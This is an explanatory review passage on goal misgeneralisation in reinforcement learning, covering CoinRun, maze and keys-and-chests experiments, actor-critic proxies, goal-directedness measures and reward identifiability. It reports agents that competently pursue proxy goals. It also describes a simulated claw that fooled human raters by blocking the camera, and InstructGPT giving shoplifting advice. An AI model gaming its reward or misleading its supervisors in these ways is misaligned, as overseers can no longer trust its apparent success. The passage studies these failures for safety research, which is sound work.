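# Goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, distribution shift and a single unsupervised attempt

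## What does it mean for an agent to learn the wrong goal and then act alone?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A high score in training shows that the behaviour earned reward there, but not which goal the software learned, because several goals may call for the same actions in the training situations. When the situations change, those goals can require different actions, and the software may still skilfully pursue the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, much as earlier work does, as learning a goal that earns high reward in the training environments but not outside them.

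In a hypothetical case, a team trains a search robot in mock buildings where the casualty is always in the room beside the exit. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the casualty and 0 otherwise. After many practice runs, it gets there quickly and reliably. The team then sends it into a real collapsed building, where it has only one attempt and the casualty is far from the exit. Radio signals can't get through the concrete, so nobody can steer the robot or call it back. "Reach the casualty" and "go to the room beside the exit" earned the same reward in every practice run, so the team will find out which goal the robot learned only when it is too late to correct it.

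### Agents, rewards and episodes

The agent is the decision-making software, and the environment is whatever it acts on. Researchers usually model the two together as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent chooses an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), the reward for each step, and the probability of each starting state. For the search robot, the state includes its own position, the walls and rubble, and the casualty's location. This is a simplification, since a real robot sees only what its camera shows and has to infer the rest.

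The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that fits the robot well, γ is 0.99, and a single reward of 1 at the end of the task is worth about 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. So the shorter route is worth more even when the reward arrives only once. At γ = 0, only the very next reward counts, so a robot two rooms away from the casualty has no grounds for preferring any direction. At γ = 1, in a small grid where the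 agent can always get to the goal eventually, every action has the same value, so the agent again has no basis for choosing.

The return that an agent can expect from a given state, if it follows a given policy, is the value of that state. Many training methods learn values alongside the policy and accordingly have two parts: the actor, which is the policy itself, and the critic, which estimates how much future reward a state or action will bring. A common way to train a critic, temporal difference learning, uses this rule:

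V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The critic adds the reward just received to its discounted estimate for the next state s′, then moves its estimate for state s a small fraction of the way (η, the learning rate) towards that sum. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero. When it first reaches the casualty, the estimate for the step just before goes up. On a later run the estimate for the step before that goes up too, and over many runs value spreads backwards from the casualty to the front door. The actor then shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. The environment gives no reward between the door and the casualty, so with this rule only the critic's learned estimates guide the robot along the way.

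All of this takes many runs, called episodes, each going from a starting state to an end state, such as reaching the casualty. After each episode, a reset puts the agent and its environment back in a starting state. This allows another try, and it also gets the agent out of wherever it ended up. In the mock building, a technician lifts the robot out of the stairwell and sets it down at the door. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *You Only Live Once* that an agent trained in episodes can rely on a reset to get out of an unfamiliar state, while an agent without resets has only its earlier experience to bring it back.

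The robot's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere, so the robot gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it achieves the goal. The reward is also sparse in CoinRun, a platform game often used in research on wrong goals, where reaching a coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns 0. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The search robot could fail in the same way, with more serious consequences.

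### What changes between training and deployment

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in deployment. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trace every shift to one or more of five sources: the starting states, how the environment produces observations, the machinery that carries out the policy, the dynamics, and the rule that generates rewards.

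Several of these shifts could affect the robot at once. It may enter through a second-floor window instead of the front door, which is a shift in starting states. Its tracks may slip on plaster dust, so that a command which used to move it a metre now moves it half a metre, which is a shift in dynamics. The casualty also lies somewhere else. Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that is fixed at reset as part of the starting state, and by that reasoning a moved casualty is a starting-state shift too. The reward turns up in a new place, but the rule is still 1 on reaching the casualty and 0 otherwise. This classification depends on what the state contains. If the state were only the robot's position, moving the casualty would have to appear as a change in the reward function.

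However it is classified, a shift in where the rewarded object lies deserves separate treatment because it can make the two candidate goals lead to different places. If a robot comes in by the window or slides about on dust, its skills may fail, but both goals still lead to the same room as long as the casualty is beside the exit.

Experimental evidence also supports treating the kinds of shift separately. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a target in a simple 30-by-30 grid, changed one component after 250 episodes, and let learning continue for 150 more. When the obstacles began to move, which alters the dynamics, DQN recovered to near its earlier success rate, but PPO recovered little, and this was the change that harmed it most. When the agent instead started from a different side of the grid, DQN stayed well below its earlier level and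 A2C made up much of the loss. The experiment covers one toy environment with five runs per condition, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt any claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" if it doesn't specify which shift. The agents in the grid also had 150 further episodes, each with a fresh start, in which to recover, while the robot has no further episodes.

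### Three failures, one of them in the reward

If the robot does not reach the casualty, at least three things may have gone wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows two of them in the same agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know beforehand. It earns positive reward for the correct next sphere and negative reward for a wrong one. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it closely.

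The researchers then changed the test conditions in two ways. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the agent's skills no longer worked in the new conditions. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered round obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward as it came in. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remained competent but pursued the goal "follow the partner" instead of "visit the spheres in the right order". It scored worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

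"Follow the partner" is an example of a proxy goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a proxy goal as a reward function that calls for similar behaviour to the true one in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. In their example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require almost the same moves until someone puts the cheese elsewhere. The intended goal is the one the designer has in mind, which here is the cheese. These terms don't imply that the agent has a desire, or even a representation of a goal in its network. Shah and colleagues explicitly require neither, and attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it.

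The remaining failure is reward misspecification, which lies with the designer. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it does not match its designer's actual preferences. They recount an experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. Making a sparse reward denser can introduce the same fault. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

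In the collapsed building, a robot with a proxy goal drives skilfully over the rubble to the room beside the exit and stays there. A robot with a capability failure gets stuck in the first heap of bricks, quite possibly on its way to the right place. If the team had instead misspecified the reward, by rewarding the robot whenever its heat sensor detected something warm and roughly the size of a person, it might park beside a radiator. It would then be doing exactly what it was rewarded for. Correcting the reward would not help the first two robots, because theirs was already correct.

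Some real cases are harder to classify, because a reward can be right in every situation its designer thought of and wrong in a rare one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes this does not happen. The assumption holds for the search robot, because a reward of 1 for reaching the casualty matches what the team wants in both the mock buildings and the ruin.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting how the world will respond to its actions and one predicting reward. Better predictions of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased towards the wrong goal, they also help the agent pursue that goal more competently. A search robot that understands rubble better, for example, would reach the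 wrong room sooner. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. Their argument is stronger for tasks where pursuing the proxy goal causes active damage than for the search robot, which may well leave the casualty unfound under either failure.

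### One attempt, with nobody to step in

Chen and colleagues coined the term single-life reinforcement learning for the setting in which an agent with prior experience must complete a task once, in one long trial, without resets or human intervention. Their motivating example is a disaster-relief robot that has to retrieve an item from a fallen building. They allow for a reward that comes only on completion, in which case the agent gets no feedback about the task until it is over. They consider agents that face new dynamics or starting states. They focus on how an agent can recover after it strays into unfamiliar states, and do not ask whether it learned the right goal.

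Research on goal misgeneralisation tends to leave out single-life learning. Langosco and colleagues mostly put a trained agent into altered levels and record where it goes, with no further learning. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training stops before deployment begins. Wrong goals and single attempts seem to have been studied mostly separately. Chen and colleagues' survey of related work omits goal misgeneralisation, which is unsurprising because the main demonstrations appeared in the same year as their paper. Three years later, Abdel Sadek and colleagues still do not discuss single-life learning.

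The separation is not complete. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports CoinRun tests of an agent that can ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, which raises the question of who is available during deployment. Shah and colleagues come closer still with a grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees and learns as it goes, without resets. The agent became good at chopping before it learned to spare the last few trees, and it usually chopped them all down. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the environment never recovered. However, the agent learned from scratch rather than bringing a proxy goal from earlier training, and it was rewarded for every tree.

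The search robot's case combines four conditions: a proxy goal that fitted everything in training, a sparse reward, a distribution shift that separates the proxy goal from the intended one, and a single attempt with no reset and nobody to step in. Experiments have mostly examined these conditions one or two at a time, so we have to infer much about all four together by combining their results.

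## How do experiments tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill?

A search robot that parks in the room beside the exit and one that gets stuck in the first heap of bricks both earn 0, so the team can't tell from the reward alone which fault it is dealing with. The robots behave differently before they earn that 0, and the difference is often easy to see in a video. It is harder to identify when someone has to define what counts as skilful behaviour and which task the skill is for.

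### From learned optimisation to goal misgeneralisation

Researchers had the idea before they had examples. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that compare possible plans and pick the one that scores best by some criterion stored inside the network. They called this internal criterion the mesa-objective, and the criterion used in training the base objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that made the network score well on it.

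Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In every training maze, a reward of 1 for reaching a door is then the same as a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might reliably reach a door, or just as reliably reach the red objects. If it goes for the red objects, its capabilities have generalised but its objective has not.

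Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal that a system seems to pursue, judging only by its behaviour. They noticed that everything has one, since even a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So it isn't enough to find a goal that fits an agent's behaviour. The goal has to explain the behaviour better than a plain description of it does.

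The first experiments came in 2022. Langosco and colleagues at first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", then adopted the name "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. Both groups dropped the assumption that the network runs a search.

### An agent or a device?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a policy earning low reward in a new environment while acting in a goal-directed manner there. Reward can be measured directly, but for goal-directedness they borrowed a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two explanations of the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device, a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the other treats it as an agent, described by what it maximises. A falling stone is better described as a device, because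 Newton's laws explain the shape of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A program that plays the board game Go is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

To turn this into numbers, take a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produced, and compute how probable it is under each explanation:

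p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) w(R), summed over all candidate reward functions R

p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | d) w(d), summed over all candidate devices d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would move in this way, and w(R) is the weight that R gets before anyone has seen the behaviour, its prior. Devices work the same way. If the agent sum is larger than the device sum, on average over the trajectories in the new environment, the policy counts as goal-directed. Starting from even odds between the two explanations, Bayes' rule gives

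p(agent | τ) = p(τ | agent) / [p(τ | agent) + p(τ | device)]

The same quantities also rank the candidate goals, because the probability of R given the behaviour is proportional to p(τ | R) w(R).

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each accessible square is a possible goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it, and all goals have equal weight. Because real agents make mistakes, the model agent takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and some other step otherwise. The calculation averages over every error rate ε from 0 to 1.

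Suppose a path has 20 steps and each is the only best step towards one particular square. By the formula in Orseau and colleagues, an agent heading for that square produces the path with probability 1/21. With about 400 squares to choose from, that goal contributes roughly 1/8,400 to the sum. Random steps in four directions would produce the same path about once in a trillion tries. Not knowing the goal beforehand lowers the path's probability under the goal explanation, but it is still over 100 million times the probability under random steps.

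The results for four kinds of path follow. The two middle columns are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent, −log p | Device, −log p | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent mostly wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
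| Start and goal moved, agent reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old position is about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation, while the wandering path favours the device explanation by about 14 to 1. The paths to the wrong and right squares both get 0.9999, so the calculation detects competence, but only the low reward shows that the competence serves the wrong goal.

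This table proves less than it might seem to, because the researchers scripted all the paths and none came from a trained network. The "misgeneralising" path is the shortest route to where the goal used to be. The "capability failure" moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to cross the old route, which it then follows. The test therefore confirms that the formulas sort clean cases correctly, but doesn't show how they would cope with the messier behaviour of a learned policy. The candidate devices were also rather weak competition. Each responds only to the type of square in front of it, so it can hardly head for a distant square except by luck. A rule that could read its own coordinates would be a more serious rival. Orseau and colleagues openly accept that the result depends on such choices. They hold that whether something is an agent is relative to an observer, who brings prior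 knowledge and a limited ability to apply either explanation.

Langosco and colleagues say their definition has limited practical use, because it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals and the calculations soon become intractable in large environments. In their experiments with trained agents, they therefore simply proposed a plausible goal that fitted the behaviour they saw.

### Could the agent have done the right thing?

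Shah and colleagues' definition adds a condition. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further adjustment. The definition covers any learning system, including those that never receive a reward.

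"Capable" is hard to define. On their provisional account, a model is capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. They illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice by giving weights to cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which fit all of Alice's choices in its training data but favour expensive night flights. It is capable of booking what Alice wants, because changing two of the three weights is enough. It is not capable of picking the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because it doesn't represent the number of daytime flights.

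A neural network has no such dials, and "quickly" has no agreed threshold, but the condition can still change how a failure is classified. Suppose the search robot drives to the exit room because its vision system can't recognise a casualty anywhere else. It earns nothing and moves purposefully, so by the first definition this is goal misgeneralisation. But if brief retraining wouldn't enable it to find the casualty, Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. The best-known example is ambiguous in the same way, as Langosco and colleagues remark that a CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Agents that train with scattered coins do learn to collect them, but they had that variety from the beginning. Their success shows that the network can learn the task, but not that brief retraining would have been enough for the original agent.

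A more practical check is to score the same agent under both goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "distinguishing levels", where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce reward under the intended one. They first confirm that the agent does well on ordinary levels, where the two goals agree. On the distinguishing levels, they then measure its return under the intended goal and, separately, under the proxy goal, which they never use for training. If the agent scores low on the intended goal but high on the proxy, the failure is hard to explain by a lack of skill. For the search robot, this would mean building a few mock ruins with the casualty far from the exit and recording how efficiently the robot reaches the exit room.

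### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

The agents in the 2022 experiments by Langosco and colleagues were networks that took the screen image as input. Unless stated otherwise, each trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it could not simply memorise a route. This variety gave the agents robust skills, but it did not separate the goal of reaching the reward from the goal of reaching its usual position, because that position stayed the same throughout training.

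In CoinRun, the researchers counted the two failures separately. They counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure and measured it on levels like those in training. They counted reaching the far end without the coin as goal misgeneralisation and measured it on levels with the coin in a random place. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes bump into the coin by accident, so they also estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate would predict, so it responded to the coin to some extent.

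Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, running 1,000 test episodes per condition and averaging over ten training runs. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. In both studies the agent heads for the end of the level, but the results differ on whether the coin still has a small influence.

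The first maze experiment has the same structure. The agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

In both games, the agent chooses between a place and an object. The second maze experiment tests colour against shape instead. A mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line at random positions, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). If the designer wanted the mouse to find yellow things, it generalised as intended. If the designer wanted it to find diagonal lines, it learned the wrong goal, but the training reward was consistent with both.

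*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a much larger experiment in which shape usually guided agents' choices more strongly than colour, the opposite of the previous result. Its 108 agents learned to reach objects with a given colour and shape in small mazes, some with one target object and some with two in succession. The researchers then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The two studies used different tasks, objects and networks, so neither result supports a general rule about which features guide an agent's choices.

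The same data help clarify what counts as a goal. Training did not teach these agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. But the researchers could give each object a single score per agent, similar to a chess rating, and predict which object the agent would favour in an unseen pair with 89.73% accuracy. An agent with such consistent preferences is not merely malfunctioning. The scores also reflected the whole training history, since agents still partly favoured features of their first target after training on another. Predictions based only on the latest training task would therefore have been less accurate.

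In the 2022 keys-and-chests experiment, an agent moved through a maze collecting keys. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

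Here the proxy goal is a means to the intended goal, not just something found in the same place. It is also hard to define. The agent does open chests, so "collect keys" is not quite right, and Langosco and colleagues settle for "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same difficulty scoring the proxy, so they counted the keys the mouse carried instead. Their distinguishing levels have at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse values keys too highly.

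### The actor and the critic can learn different proxies

All four experiments used an actor and a critic that shared an image-processing network. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and the critic separately and found that they had learned different things.

The first test compared the values that the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

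To find out which feature at the end of the level raised the critic's value estimate, they computed how strongly its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Such maps are hard to interpret and would not by themselves rule out some effect of the coin, so the comparison of images is stronger evidence. Together, the two results suggest that the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

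They then made the wall permeable. An actor heading for whatever the critic valued most should stop at the wall, or pass through and come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even though the critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor's proxy is therefore "move right" and the critic's is "be at the wall", and neither is the intended goal of reaching the coin.

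Nothing in training could have exposed the mismatch. The coin lay next to the wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so no agent ever had anywhere further right to go. The researchers point out that an actor could therefore pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. Correcting the critic, or inspecting it and finding nothing wrong, would not be enough to ensure that the actor has the right goal.

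Inspecting critics is otherwise a promising idea. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) change one detail of an observation at a time and record how the critic's estimate changes. They found that the estimate depends strongly on the agent's inventory of tools and raw materials, which serves as a measure of progress through the episode. This is sensible for a critic to learn, but it is similar enough to the preference for keys to be worth watching. Given the permeable wall result, however, inspecting the critic shows what it has learned, not necessarily where the agent will go.

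The mismatch could also change the goal of an agent that keeps learning during its single attempt. The critic's estimates guide changes to the policy, so an agent that starts out moving right might gradually learn to stay at the wall, which is also a wrong goal. This is an inference from how actor-critic methods work, because the CoinRun agent did not learn during the test.

### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

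Before the permeable wall test, "move right" and "go to the tall wall" described the actor's behaviour equally well. The test distinguished between them by using a level where they lead to different places. In principle, enough such levels can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, under strong assumptions such as that the agent sees everything and acts optimally. In practice, someone has to think of each rival explanation before they can build a level to test it.

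Without those assumptions, the prospects are worse. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone could predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, even assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world. An observer who has watched the search robot in a hundred mock buildings faces a limit of this kind, and watching it in more buildings of the same sort won't remove that limit.

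Goals may also come in degrees. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid full of monsters, where picking up a shield protects it in a collision. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. However, it collected fewer shields than a pure shield-seeker would. The researchers place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", so a definition that sorts behaviour into one goal or another fits this agent poorly.

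In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) think there is a more basic problem, which is that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Adding a detail to the description of a goal can always produce a different goal that fits equally well. They also criticise the measure proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). That measure takes a given goal, constructs model policies that pursue it at every level of competence, and calculates how much better than chance the most accurate of them predicts the agent. It has the advantage of recognising a clumsy agent as goal-directed. But Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish pursuing it from wandering about.

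These objections count against the idea that a network contains one true goal that someone could read off. They count less against the practical use of the concept, and the critics themselves say they are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics. The description "it goes to the corner" is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in the next maze. Most finer distinctions between goals make no practical difference. In the flight example, weights of 0.999, −5 and 2 are strictly a different goal from 1, −5 and 2, but Alice gets the same bad flight. For the search robot, "the room beside the exit" and "the first room with a window" are worth telling apart only if they are different rooms in the ruin, and the team doesn't know the ruin's layout in advance.

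Goal misgeneralisation can also be hard to tell from a misspecified reward. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, as only a "possible example" of goal misgeneralisation. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model gave detailed advice. It may have learned the goal "be informative" instead of "be informative unless it does harm", because its training contained mostly innocent questions, on which the two goals call for the same answers. However, the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. They might have given the shoplifting advice a good rating, in which case the model did what its training rewarded and the fault lies in the reward.

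Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's developers, who guessed that the ratings for such answers would have been noisy, with some raters for and some against. The classification then depends on what the raters would have preferred if the model had politely declined, which never happened. In CoinRun, anybody can look up the reward for touching the coin. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the same behaviour can be classified either way, and the training record may not show which classification is correct.

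A wrong goal is also hard to tell from a lack of skill in agents that plan. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents which generate their own intermediate targets often trust targets that are impossible to reach. Such an agent may steer competently towards a place that doesn't exist, even though its final goal is correct. From outside, this can look like a wrong goal, but adding a component that rejects infeasible targets improved performance.

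### Reading goals from a network's internals

When an agent's behaviour is consistent with several goals, examining the network may help distinguish between them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of the maze networks from the 2022 experiments. During this network's training, the cheese could appear anywhere within a five-by-five area in the upper right, not only in the corner.

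They first studied behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse comes to a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the usual summary, that the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, is too simple for this network, though the less rigid training may partly explain this. The mouse's choice wasn't random either, since a simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the one between the fork and the cheese. Cheese attracted the mouse more when it was nearby. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails.

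The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. To check that these channels influence the mouse, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then edited just one of the layer's 32,768 activity values, and the mouse often set off for the corresponding spot as though the cheese were there. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other parts that track the cheese, which they hadn't found.

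If a network represents where the cheese is and often goes there, a failure to recognise cheese can't explain why it goes to the corner at other times. This makes the evidence for a wrong goal much stronger than it would be from behaviour alone.

A different approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In training, the goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The test environments varied both positions. A designer can read the tree to check whether any of its tests refers to the goal's position, without needing new levels. However, the environment is very small, and a policy that works from camera images would be much harder to write as a readable tree.

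Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable signature inside networks, since different networks can do the same thing in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against reading goals from networks, because goals are much harder to find in raw weights than in a network's activity. Mini and colleagues also studied the activity of one particular network, without assuming that another would look the same.

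Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to language models in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a grid written out as text. They also trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, which gave them a rough map of where the model "believed" things were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Those moves look like attempts to reach the right goal using a wrong map. An observer who saw only the model's behaviour might have mistaken this lack of skill for the absence of a goal.

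However, only about 70% of the map's squares are correct, and the real grid still accounted for the model's moves slightly better overall (about 87% against 82.5%). The same study also found behaviour similar to that seen in the keys-and-chests environment. When the researchers left a useless key in a grid without a door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

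The study did not establish the kind of causal link that made the maze result convincing. Editing one layer of the language model, at the positions where the probe had worked, did not change the model's moves. Only edits across all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain positions in the text. A probe can therefore recover information about a goal without showing that the model uses that information, in that place, to choose its actions. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

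## Why do sparse rewards leave the goal undetermined?

An agent's goal is hard to work out after training partly because training may never have settled it. In the mock buildings, the search robot's reward was the same whether it was looking for the casualty or only heading for the exit room, and more practice there would not have separated the two goals. The main cause lies in the training situations. A single number at the end of a run carries little information, but feedback at every step could leave the goal just as undetermined.

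### Different rewards can fit the same evidence

Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer usually can't find a unique answer, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change what an agent should do in any environment. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may be that only x carries a reward, or that square y carries a smaller one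 and the agent passes through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching the agent in the same grid for longer won't show which is true. Moving the walls can, because if x is now eleven steps away and y only four, an agent that goes to y must find y rewarding too.

Amin and Singh also measured how uncertain the rewards remain after an agent is observed in a single environment. They simulated agents in 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even in the best of their many estimates from a single maze, the value of the worst-estimated square was off by more than 5 on average. Observing the agent in more mazes, with walls placed to distinguish between the remaining candidate reward functions, was an effective way to identify the rewards.

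In inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown, whereas the robot's designers wrote the reward themselves and the robot receives it. In both cases, though, evidence from one set of situations constrains the reward only in those situations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner who sees every possible episode in an environment, together with its exact return, can work out the reward for everything that can happen there, apart from some adjustments that never affect the best policy. The learner finds out nothing about the reward for events that can't happen there. In the mock buildings, the robot can never enter the exit room while the casualty lies somewhere else, so a reward function that gives 1 for doing so and one that gives 0 both fit the complete record.

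This gap does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the missing rewards belong to events that never occur. Skalse and colleagues show that it can do harm when a learned reward is used in a new environment. On a dry floor, for example, the command "forward" always takes the robot to the next square, so its behaviour there gives no information about the reward for slipping sideways. A reward function inferred from that behaviour could assign any value to a slip. On plaster dust, where slips are common, the inferred reward for "forward" could therefore also take any value. This result assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

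These theorems apply to algorithms that learn an explicit reward function from unlimited data, while the search robot learns a policy and a critic from a limited number of runs. The theorems identify which reward functions the data can't distinguish, but not which of them a particular learner will learn. Skalse and colleagues expect that to depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

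### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills. If the robot had practised in only one building, it could have memorised the turns, and it would get lost in any other building. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment.

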